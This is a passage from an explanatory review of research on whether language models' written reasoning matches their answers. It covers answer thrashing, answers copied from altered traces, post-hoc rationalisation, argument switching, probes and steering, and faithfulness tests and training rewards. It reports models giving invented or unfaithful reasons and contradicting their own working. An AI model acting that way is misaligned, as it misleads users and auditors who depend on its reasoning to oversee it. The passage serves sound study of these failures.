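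Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, did not make the failure rarer, as it should have if unlucky random choices were the cause. The failure occurred in 57 of 900 runs at temperature 0, 53 at 0.5 and 51 at 1.

The overall failure rate was more stable than the individual failures. When the researchers reran the 31 original problems at temperature 0, the failure returned only 46% of the time. At that setting a model should write nearly the same text on every run, so small differences must have been enough to change the declared answer. Repeating a problem is therefore a useful check. If one run gives True and another gives False, the user has a reason to read the working.

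A more structured prompt reduced the errors from 34 in 300 problems to none. It asked Claude to look up and fill in the result of every step, and it ended with a line for the final answer. The standard prompt had asked for only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote about 350 tokens of working anyway. The structured prompt therefore changed both the form of the working and the place for the answer, and the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

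Claude wrote this working as part of its reply, so a model's answer can contradict its reasoning even without a separate reasoning channel. The problem seems quite specific, though. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini made no errors on the seven-step problems that used a single operator, although GPT-4o did make some when the operators were mixed. A True-or-False answer can only contradict the reasoning by reversing its conclusion, so these results don't show how often a model that concludes 70% would report 60%.

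### Answer thrashing

In those logic problems, Claude contradicted its working without comment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's pre-release testing, describes training transcripts in which the model repeatedly comments on such a contradiction. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

In the published example, the model has to find S, the area of a triangle. It reaches the equation −½S = −12, so S is 24. But it writes 48, notes the mistake, and then writes 48 again. In the trace, it writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and attributes the error to a demon. Its reply correctly derives S = 24 but gives the area as 48 in the next sentence.

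A reader could therefore find this disagreement in the reply without seeing the trace. That isn't possible in the tonsil example, where the printed reply contains only the wrong answer.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to an error in training. Training rewarded the model for giving the recorded answer to each problem, and for this one that was 48. This made the model more likely to write "48", while its arithmetic still produced 24. The two answers then competed whenever the model had to state one.

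Evidence from inside the model supports this explanation, though it comes from a single transcript. The researchers traced the written "48" back to a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that promotes writing that number. The feature was active while the model processed the problem statement, before it did any arithmetic. A tool that describes internal activity in words also produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

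The model's arithmetic stayed correct, even though it doesn't support the answer of 48. For a post-hoc rationalisation, the model would have needed to change the arithmetic to justify 48, as in the earlier trigonometry example with the made-up cosine.

In its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts. Thrashing was about 70% less frequent in that model's training than in Opus 4.6's, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct response in the text meant for the user, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

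The same card revises the explanation because thrashing also affected things like variable names in code, which a wrong recorded answer can't explain. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause it. If so, a model might thrash whenever the text it needs to write closely resembles something it has memorised.

The risk to ordinary users from thrashing itself appears small. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind when people used Opus 4.6 in its pilot, and expects it to be rare in both models outside training.

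Anthropic's later *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) tracks related behaviour, distinguishing prolonged uncertainty from outbursts of frustration. Mythos 5 had more outbursts than Opus 4.8 but less prolonged uncertainty. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) counts training transcripts in which the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. The share never exceeded 4% for Opus 5, but it passed 10% early in one stage of Opus 4.8's training. These figures are far higher than 0.01% because they measure something broader. In the card's example, the model switches 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 because it finds both answers to a probability problem defensible. The model in this example is undecided, whereas Opus 4.6 had worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48.

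An auditor should treat the two cases differently. The triangle trace supports only 24, whereas a trace that switches between answers 30 times supports both to some extent, and its final answer may depend mainly on when the model stops.

### A wrong total in the prompt

The 48 in the triangle problem came from training, but a competing number can also come from the prompt. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, changed digits in the results, and gave the altered traces to five reasoning models as the models' own "previous thought". They included a model's result on a problem only if the model could solve that problem without the altered trace.

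In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The correct product is 159,973,388,714,262, and the researchers changed one digit to get 159,973,389,714,262. The model then worked through the multiplication again. Its last step was to add 38,697,082 to a running total of 159,973,350,017,180. Those two numbers add up to the correct product, but the model wrote down the altered product.

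The two products differ by only a million in 160 trillion, so a reader would have to redo the last addition to find the mismatch.

Cui and colleagues measured the effect with the formula

r = D<sub>T</sub> / (2D<sub>T</sub> − D<sub>C</sub>),

where D<sub>T</sub> is the number of digits they altered and D<sub>C</sub> is the number of those altered digits that appeared in the model's answer. A model that copies none of them scores 0.5, and one that copies all of them scores 1. If it copies one of two, it scores 2/(4 − 1), or about 0.67. On multiplication, with one to six altered digits and no warning, the average was 0.58 for OpenAI's o1, 0.70 for Doubao, and 0.75 for both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models generally resisted better when more digits were wrong.

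Warnings did not always help. On word problems with one altered digit, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00 even when they were warned that the previous thought was wrong and told to ignore it. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 1.00 to 0.83 with that warning, and to 0.50 when the researchers also started its reply with a rejection of the earlier work.

The experiment included only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 gave no final answer to some of them. The models date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But the experiment does show that a model can write correct steps and still take its final number from elsewhere in the conversation.

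Cui and colleagues think that the models relied on the supplied result and checked it only briefly. DeepSeek-R1 spent much less time on the altered problems than on the originals. It should have taken longer if it had both solved the problem and checked the old work. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model is less likely to change a visible answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

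A number may have a weaker effect when it is presented as the user's suggestion. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on word problems, two of the eight challenges named a wrong number, yet the model changed to a wrong answer on only 4.3% of the questions. The comparison is loose because the model was different and the problems were much easier.

An ordinary revision prompt creates a similar situation, because the first answer is usually still in the conversation. A model that reconsiders its 60% forecast might reason its way to 70% and then repeat the earlier 60%. A user would probably interpret this as the model confirming its forecast.

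### Forecasts compared with calculations

Li and colleagues attribute the lower share of hand-off failures on word problems to the answer being the last step of the calculation, which leaves little opportunity for the trace to end on one value and the reply to give another.

If they are right, a reply should be more likely to depart from the answer reached in the reasoning when that answer is an estimate that doesn't come from arithmetic than when it is calculated. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested forecasts or percentages. A trace about the tram line might mention 60% as the old forecast, 65% as a cautious update and 75% as the result of doubling the odds. If the trace then settles on 70%, the reply could still give one of the other figures, because they are also plausible and no calculation rules them out. In a word problem, 70 might be the only number that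 completes the calculation.

The direct evidence for this is weak. The trace was still right for 8 of the 25 changed answers on word problems and 34 of the 67 on general knowledge, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hand-off failures were also rarer per question on word problems (about 1.4%) than on general knowledge (about 6.1%). But the word problems were very easy for Qwen3-32B, which may have lowered the failure rate for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

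A model's answer can contradict its reasoning even when the answer is calculated, as happened with the triangle's area, the True-or-False chains and the altered product. These failures are the easiest to confirm because anyone can redo the working. A reader can't recalculate a forecast of 70% in the same way, so the published examples probably overstate how much of the problem lies in arithmetic.

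With forecasts, it can be unclear whether a hand-off failure has occurred. If the trace ends at 70% and the reply gives 55%, there was a hand-off failure. But when the trace ends with "approval is now more likely" and the reply gives 55%, the model may have settled on a higher number and failed to report it, or it may not have chosen a number until it wrote the reply. Asking the model to end its reasoning with a specific percentage would make these two cases easier to tell apart.

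## When the reasons are written to fit a number already chosen

Unlike a hand-off failure, post-hoc rationalisation may leave no disagreement between the reasoning and the answer. Suppose the tram model tends to lower its forecast whenever a user asks again, and so lowers it to 55%. It could then write that everyone had expected the committee's endorsement and that tram projects often run short of money. These reasons support 55%, so an auditor who compared them with the forecast would find no disagreement.

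Evidence of rationalisation has to come from outside a single reply. Researchers either change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of two names in a question, or examine the model's internal activity from before it writes its reasons.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that the wording of a prompt can bias a model's answer without the model mentioning the bias in its explanation. The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues looked for post-hoc reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. They pointed out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. If the endorsement alone led the model to settle on 65%, and the rationale then names the endorsement, the rationale is true even though the model wrote it afterwards. Researchers have since found invented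 reasons on ordinary questions with no planted bias, and have detected some answers inside the model before the reasoning begins.

### Correct answers with invented workings

Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, mentioned earlier, is a simple example. Claude said it carried the 1, but it had combined a rough total with a separately calculated last digit. The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95, so both methods give the same answer, and a reader who repeats the described steps will find no mistake. The description probably comes from explanations of addition in the model's training text, because the actual computation left no written record for the model to consult.

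Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found more serious cases in harder mathematics. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university competition, and examined only the replies with correct final answers. One problem is to find every positive whole number *n* for which the equation 2a<sup>n</sup> + 3b<sup>n</sup> = 4c<sup>n</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking mode off, correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. For *n* = 2 it tried one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger *n*, but its reply contains no such examination.

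The written argument doesn't establish the answer, so the model must have got it some other way, perhaps by guessing. Memory of published solutions doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers found similar gaps on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training. The gaps also recurred too often to be random slips. When the researchers ran the affected problems again, 65% of the new replies had a gap, compared with 18.8% in general. The strongest models also classified the same steps as illogical when they read them in a new conversation.

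### The same answer to opposite questions

In another experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues asked pairs of questions that need opposite answers. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" in 198 of 200 replies. In the published example, it reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it should have answered "Yes", but it answered "No" in 126 of 200 replies. Many of these replies included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

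This is *argument switching*. The reasons in each reply support its answer, so a reader has to compare the replies to see that the model changed its standard but still answered "No".

The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about facts such as film release dates and book lengths, with ten replies to each question. The researchers flagged a pair if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general leaning towards "Yes" or "No" on that type of question. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had only two flagged pairs. These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

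Ambiguous questions could explain the lowest flagged rates. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filters and judged about 2% of them ambiguous, and nine of the 16 model configurations had flagged rates below 2%. Ambiguity on that scale can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.5%.

Another possibility is that word order affects which facts a model recalls. It might remember one release date for a film when the title comes first in the question and a different date when it comes second. The model would then be reasoning from bad information, not rationalising. In a typical model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in about half of the flagged pairs, so recall could account for many of those. In another 18%, the model cited the same facts but argued differently, which recall can't explain.

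The researchers also looked for the leaning inside Llama-3.3-70B before it began to reason. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, to predict how often the model answers "Yes" to a given type of question. On types not used in training, the best probe accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. This supports the idea that the leaning exists before the reasons do. However, the researchers chose the best probe from many, and it predicts the leaning for a type of question, not the answer to an individual question.

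### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for *early commitment*, in which a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They used probes to predict each answer from the model's internal activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts.

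Let μ<sub>yes</sub> be the average activity on questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and μ<sub>no</sub> the average on those it answered "no". The probe is the difference between them,

w = μ<sub>yes</sub> − μ<sub>no</sub>,

and its score for a new question is the cosine similarity between w and the activity on that question. A high score predicts "yes".

The table shows how well the probes worked on each task and how much accuracy improved on average when the models reasoned before answering. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

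| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 |

The models hardly needed written reasoning to identify anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima using an iPhone, and the probe predicted those answers almost perfectly. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most.

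A high AUC shows that the answer can be predicted from the model's activity at that point, but not that the model has finished deciding. An easy question largely determines its answer, so a probe could succeed even if the model worked the answer out again in its reasoning. The early answers could also still change, since the models reversed between 52% and 78% of their correct answers on the anachronism task when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version.

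Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding that direction to the model's activity while the model wrote, a technique called steering. This often reversed correct answers, and more often than steering equally strongly in random directions. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support its new answer. Asked whether a sentence was plausible, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

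Steering gives stronger evidence than prediction because it changes the outcome. But the researchers kept steering the model until it had written its final answer, so they may have affected that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. They acknowledge this and suggest a further test in which steering stops before the answer.

The results also seem weaker for reasoning models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the only one tested, the probe exceeded an AUC of 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that such models determine most of their answers during the reasoning.

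A model that commits to an answer early does not necessarily give unfaithful reasons for it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak.

None of these probes predicted a percentage, and a revised forecast would be harder to study than a yes-or-no answer. When a user asks the tram model to reconsider its 60%, that figure is already in the conversation, so a probe that found "60" in the model's activity before the new reasoning began might only be detecting the old answer. To show that the model had already chosen its revised number, the probe would have to predict that number in cases where it differs from the first.

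### Reasoning that continues after the answer settles

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer at each step of the reasoning in nine open models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal activity into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if its probability was above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

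They call each disagreement a mismatch because the model chose its number before it wrote the reasons. The final number may still follow from those reasons.

The researchers sorted the disagreements with five automatic detectors, which fired 168,302 times. Of these firings, 58.0% were for "confabulated steps", in which the model kept writing plausible reasoning while the probability of the answer hardly changed. They interpret this as a sign that the model had already settled on an answer and the remaining text was for show. The percentage is a share of detector firings, not of steps or replies, and one step could trigger several detectors.

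Other checks partly support that interpretation. In 314 replies with confabulated steps, the answer the model was committed to never changed during one of those steps. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step also reduced accuracy less than cutting it off at a random one, which suggests the answer did not depend on the text that followed.

One result is harder to reconcile with the idea that models settle on an answer early and then keep writing. The detector for "premature convergence" fires when a model commits to the answer at least two steps before the text states it. This should be common if the idea is right, but the detector did not fire in 85% of the confabulated steps. Some of the steps may be the reverse case, where the text has already stated the answer while the measured probability stays low, since that also combines a disagreement with an unchanging probability.

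The measure may be unstable. On one set of general-knowledge questions, timing agreement was about 90% for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but only 19% for the 14-billion version. Model size can't easily explain that pattern. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect early commitment to a wrong one. A forecast has no correct answer at the time it is made, so researchers would have to track the number the model eventually gives.

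An auditor who reads only the text is unlikely to recognise these steps. Three language models given only the written reasoning agreed well with one another, but they classified 82% of the cases as premature convergence instead. Training may also change what an auditor should look for. Among 32-billion-parameter models, confabulated steps made up 57.6% of detector firings in the ordinary Qwen2.5 and 37.4% in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. High-confidence contradictions between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

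### False labels, then corrected ones

A more direct test for rationalisation is to add irrelevant information and see whether the verdict and its reasons change. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to choose the better of two summaries. The summaries carried labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older text-extraction program. In most of the tests, one language model had written both as paraphrases, so they were similar in quality. Two people compared 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

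In the main revision test, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then judged again with the labels the other way round. The researchers compared three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, the *evidence-locking* prompt, made the judge write notes on those four criteria, with quotations, before scoring. The judge could not then edit the notes and had to base its scores on them alone.

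| Prompt | Ties with no labels | Ties with false labels | Verdict changed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0% | 0% | 76–85% |
| Four criteria | 71–84% | 7–21% | 76–82% |
| Locked evidence | 82–94% | 82–92% | 5–22% |

Ties explain part of the difference between direct and locked judges. A judge that always picks a winner between two nearly equal summaries is easily swayed to pick the other one, whereas a judge that calls a tie has no winner to reverse. But being able to call a tie isn't enough to keep a judge from being swayed. With no labels, the four-criteria judges also called most pairs ties, but they abandoned most of those ties once false labels appeared, while the locked judges kept theirs.

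A judge that chose a summary partly because of its label should reconsider when told the label was wrong. Its mistake was relying on the label when it could read both summaries. Such labels can be informative, since these judges preferred a language model's summary to an extraction program's in at least 97% of genuine comparisons. But when the judges compared two paraphrases by the same model, even the "true" labels were false, and a judge that had relied on the texts would have had no reason to change its verdict.

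The judges may also have changed their verdicts so often because they were corrected. A judge that picked at random would change its verdict half the time, so random choice alone doesn't explain rates of 76% to 85%. But the experiment had no condition in which the judge answered again with the same labels. The paper's results also conflict on whether the false labels had influenced the direct judges. Its main measure shows that the labels barely shifted verdicts towards the summary they favoured, while its appendix describes strong anchoring on them. If the main measure is right, many judges probably changed their verdicts because someone had corrected them, much as models do when a user challenges an answer.

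The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations written with and without labels, using a distance of

δ = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

where 0 means that the two texts have the same embedding. They report average distances of 0.75 to 0.81.

It is unclear whether this is more than ordinary rewording. The researchers turned random sampling off, so chance differences between runs should be small, but any change to a prompt can alter the wording of a reply. A fair baseline would add something meaningless to the prompt, such as the labels "A" and "B", and measure how much the explanation changes. The closest comparison in the paper is a test that padded one summary with redundant text, which changed the direct judges' explanations by only 0.14 to 0.18.

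That comparison would suggest that the labels did far more than cause rewording, but the larger figures, 0.75 to 0.81, are doubtful. By the paper's formula, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5. Unrelated texts should score about zero, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score well above that. The paper also defines a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the larger figures may be that share instead.

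The evidence that the explanations moved *towards* the labels is also weak. The researchers checked whether each explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. It was closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three models. These figures don't show that the labels had any effect without the same measurement on explanations written with no labels.

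Locking the notes stops the judge from rewriting its evidence after it has chosen a winner, which limits one form of rationalisation. But the judge could still choose a winner while reading the summaries and then select quotations that support that choice.

### Writing the verdict before the critique

Evidence locking forces a judge to write its reasons first, but Zhang and colleagues found that, in seven of eight settings, critique and verdict agreed better when the verdict came first. The settings combined two models that wrote the answers, two judges and two subjects (medicine and science). Each judge decided whether an answer met a criterion, and GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the critique supported that decision.

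Critiques written after the verdict agreed with it more often than critiques written before it, even though a later critique can't have influenced the verdict. High agreement can result from fitting the critique to a decision already made, so it doesn't show that the reasons led to the verdict. Suppose a criterion requires a medical answer to mention both nausea and dosage, and the answer mentions only nausea. A judge that has already written "True" can praise the mention of nausea and leave out the dosage. A judge that writes its critique first may note the missing dosage and still write "True", which the auditor would count as inconsistent.

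The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The verdict-first prompt asked for a "brief justification", while the critique-first prompt set no length limit, and a shorter text contains fewer statements that could contradict the verdict.

Writing the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, in a comparison that also included judges that wrote no critique. Compared with critique-first judges, verdict-first judges were better at recognising answers that deserved credit and worse at recognising those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. For such a judge, writing the critique first could do more harm than writing it afterwards.

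Agreement was also lower for ratings than for true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, even though the auditor's instructions allowed small differences in ratings. Some meaning is lost in translating words to a scale, and it is easier to write reasons that support "False" than reasons that support 6/10 but not 3/10. Comparing the agreement rates of a yes-or-no judge and one that gives numbers is therefore a poor way to find out which rationalises more.

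### When the invented reasons don't fit

Models that answer first don't always produce reasoning that supports the answer. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer before reasoning, and made small changes to the questions. They inserted stray characters and fragments of words into a problem in which Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave the correct answer, 16. Its reasoning then counted one of the fragments as a fourth person with 2 balloons, reached a total of 18, and included a remark that this differed from the answer.

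In another case, a model changed "Sophist" to "Sophocles" in its reasoning, which made the argument support the correct answer. An auditor could see the mismatch in the balloon problem without outside information, but would have to check the facts to find the fault in this one. The study counts both as wrong reasoning, so it gives no separate rate for mismatches that an auditor could see without outside information.

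The clearest figures are for Llama-3-8B on school word problems. Among the questions it had originally answered correctly, after the disturbance it kept the correct answer with sound reasoning in 39.0% of cases, kept it with faulty reasoning in 14.7%, and lost it in the rest. So about 27% of the answers that stayed correct had faulty reasoning. Inserting random text had much of the same effect, with the model keeping the correct answer but giving faulty reasoning in 10.0% of cases. These results cover an unusual set of questions, because the model could solve only 16.1% of the problems when it had to answer before working them out.

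The steering experiment by Cox and colleagues also produced many visible mismatches. GPT-5-mini judged a sample of 200 replies in which steering had caused a wrong answer, and found that in 148 of them the conclusion did not follow from the written reasoning. One model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest" as implausible. Strong steering can also garble reasoning in general, so early commitment probably causes visible mismatches less often than this in normal use.

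These cases limit what an auditor can infer from a mismatch. The made-up calculation at the start, in which a mismatch lowered the probability of rationalisation, assumed that rationalised replies contradict their number less often than other replies do. If both kinds did so equally often, a mismatch would leave that probability unchanged. The inference is safer for a capable model that is good at making its reasons fit. A weaker model could settle on 55% in advance, fail to defend it, and still write "more likely" beside it.

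## Experiments that tell the causes apart

To find out why a reply pairs 55% with "more likely", researchers can change the written reasons and check whether the number changes too. For example, they could edit the tram rationale so that the finance committee rejects the plan, then ask the model for its number again. If the forecast stays at 65%, the model probably isn't relying on that text. If it falls to 40%, the text can affect the number, although the model may have reached its original number in some other way.

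### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasons

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced an early set of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question, then chose an answer.

In the truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same final answer without any of the reasoning, it probably doesn't need the reasoning. Removing all of it changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

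In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper describes this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% was slightly closer. The test counts the changed answer as evidence that the model uses its reasoning, even though 4.67% doesn't follow from that reasoning.

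A third approach, used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), replaces all of the reasoning with a single "..." and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues also used addition problems, which the model had to answer with a number. Models were more likely to give the same total with and without written working when they were larger or the sums were easier. An unchanged total could mean that the model settled on it early or that it redid the missing calculation internally. The researchers acknowledge that they could not independently observe how the model reached its answers.

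### When the last line states the answer

Reasoning often ends with a line such as "The answer is 24". A test that edits this line may measure copying instead of reasoning, because the model can copy the edited answer. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* with Qwen 2.5-3B on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words.

| Text given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and full reasoning | 0.82 |
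| Line before the answer corrupted | 0.83 |
| Answer line corrupted | 0.29 |
| Answer line deleted | 0.35 |
| Question only | 0.09 |

Corrupting the line before the answer had no measurable effect. The reasoning helped, since accuracy was higher without the answer line than without any reasoning, but most of the model's accuracy depended on having an answer to copy.

The same thing happened with numbers. On school word problems, corrupting the last third of the reasoning cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Garcia then removed the answer line and repeated the test on 300 problems. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. In another test, the model was right 95% of the time when it read corrupted reasoning with a correct answer line, and 40% of the time when it read correct reasoning with a wrong answer line.

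This critique applies less to the original mistake test than Garcia suggests. Garcia left the text after the inserted mistake unchanged, whereas Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite all of it, including the answer line. They had also noticed that the final steps usually state the answer, so they reworded only the earlier part of the reasoning in their paraphrase test.

The effect also weakens in larger models. On 100 word problems with correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3-14B still followed it 48% of the time on a more strongly worded version of the test. Garcia tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters, so the problem may be small in today's leading models.

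The model should normally copy the answer line, because it wrote that line itself and its final answer should agree with it. Garcia's results suggest that the model usually carries the answer over correctly, but they don't show how it produced the line. To test that, Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own reasoning and asked for an answer. The answer was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the reasoning was finished, so the reasoning evidently helped. But the model could solve only 1.5% of these problems from the question alone, so it had little chance to commit early to a correct answer. The result could be different on easier questions.

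Garcia recommends comparing accuracy with and without the reasoning, recording where the answer appears in the reasoning, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. For a forecast, an experimenter should also delete phrases like "so I will say 70%" before testing whether the rest of the rationale supports the number. The same caution applies to the probabilities Li and colleagues measured just after the trace, since a trace may end with the answer.

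### Training models to use their reasoning

Many reasoning models learn from outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct. These rewards give a model no direct incentive to write reasoning that it uses or that others can follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties before and after training.

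Their first measure, causal importance, uses truncation. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading the first k tokens of a trace with T tokens. The score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>T</sub>),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when p<sub>k</sub> equals p<sub>T</sub>. Suppose the probability of the final answer stays at 10% for the first half of the trace, then jumps to 90%. The divergence is about 0.53 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so the score is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% throughout, the score is zero.

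The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask a verifier model for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks. Accuracy improved, but the causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason did 18 points better. The low scores therefore seem to identify tasks where the model didn't need its written reasoning.

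Sufficiency does not detect mismatches because it does not compare the verifier's number with the model's. If a trace clearly supports 24 and the reply gives 48, the verifier can answer 24 both times and the trace scores 1.

When the researchers also added each measure to the reward, both scores rose and accuracy held up. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got a less favourable result with truncation as a reward for a different model, Gemma-3-4B. A model can earn this reward by writing so little useful reasoning that its answer is close to a guess and any cut may change it. A reward based on inserted mistakes has a similar flaw, because a model that catches the mistake keeps its answer and loses the reward. In their experiment, that reward reduced the share of traces with signs of self-correction from 18% to 12%.

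CRoS instead shuffles the steps and keeps their wording. Its score is

F = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(shuffled orders),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. The researchers gave this reward only for correct answers.

| Added reward | Traces that explicitly derive the answer | Average length in tokens |
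|---|---|---|
| Truncation, based on whether the answer changes | 27% | 350 |
| Truncation, based on causal importance | 30% | 316 |
| CRoS | 74% | 1,762 |

When a trace derives its answer, an auditor can compare the derivation with the final number. Such a trace doesn't prove that the trained model used the derivation, because CRoS calculates its scores with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Shuffling also moves any line that states the answer. In one of Garcia's tests, accuracy was 94% when the correct answer line came last and 15% when it came first, so CRoS may partly reward putting the answer at the end.

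To address this concern, Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted at different points in the trace a sentence that gave away the answer. The CRoS score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, and the mistake test score from 0.36 to 0.54. The CRoS range is narrower, but the scores use different scales. The highest CRoS score was about 70% above the lowest, compared with 50% for the mistake test, so these results don't establish that CRoS is less sensitive to where the answer appears.

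When a hint in the prompt changed their answer, models trained with CRoS acknowledged it 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model. But they also had the highest sycophancy score in the study, 0.218, compared with 0.139 after training on outcomes alone. Such a model might explain a revision more honestly but also give way to the user more often.

### Giving altered reasons to a second model

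Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, varied only the rationale that one model passes to another. A verifier received evidence, a proposed answer and a rationale, then returned a final answer and judged whether the output was supported. On 400 questions, they used the original rationale, a harmless paraphrase, a version with a wrong name or date, and one that implied a different answer.

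The corrupted rationales changed the support judgement on 34% to 55% of questions, depending on the dataset and type of corruption, but changed the final answer on only 2% to 30%. Paraphrases changed the judgement on 1% to 4%. When the researchers reran the original rationales to measure ordinary variation, the judgement changed on 1.5% of questions, so corruption affected the judgement far more than noise did.

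Much of the difference between answers and judgements comes from the task. The verifier could see the proposed answer and often confirm it from the evidence, even when the rationale contained an error. The prompt also included an instruction to check the rationale. Without that instruction, corrupting the rationale changed the judgement on 10% to 22% of questions. DeepSeek-R1 largely ignored the rationale, and its judgement changed on only 2% to 8%.

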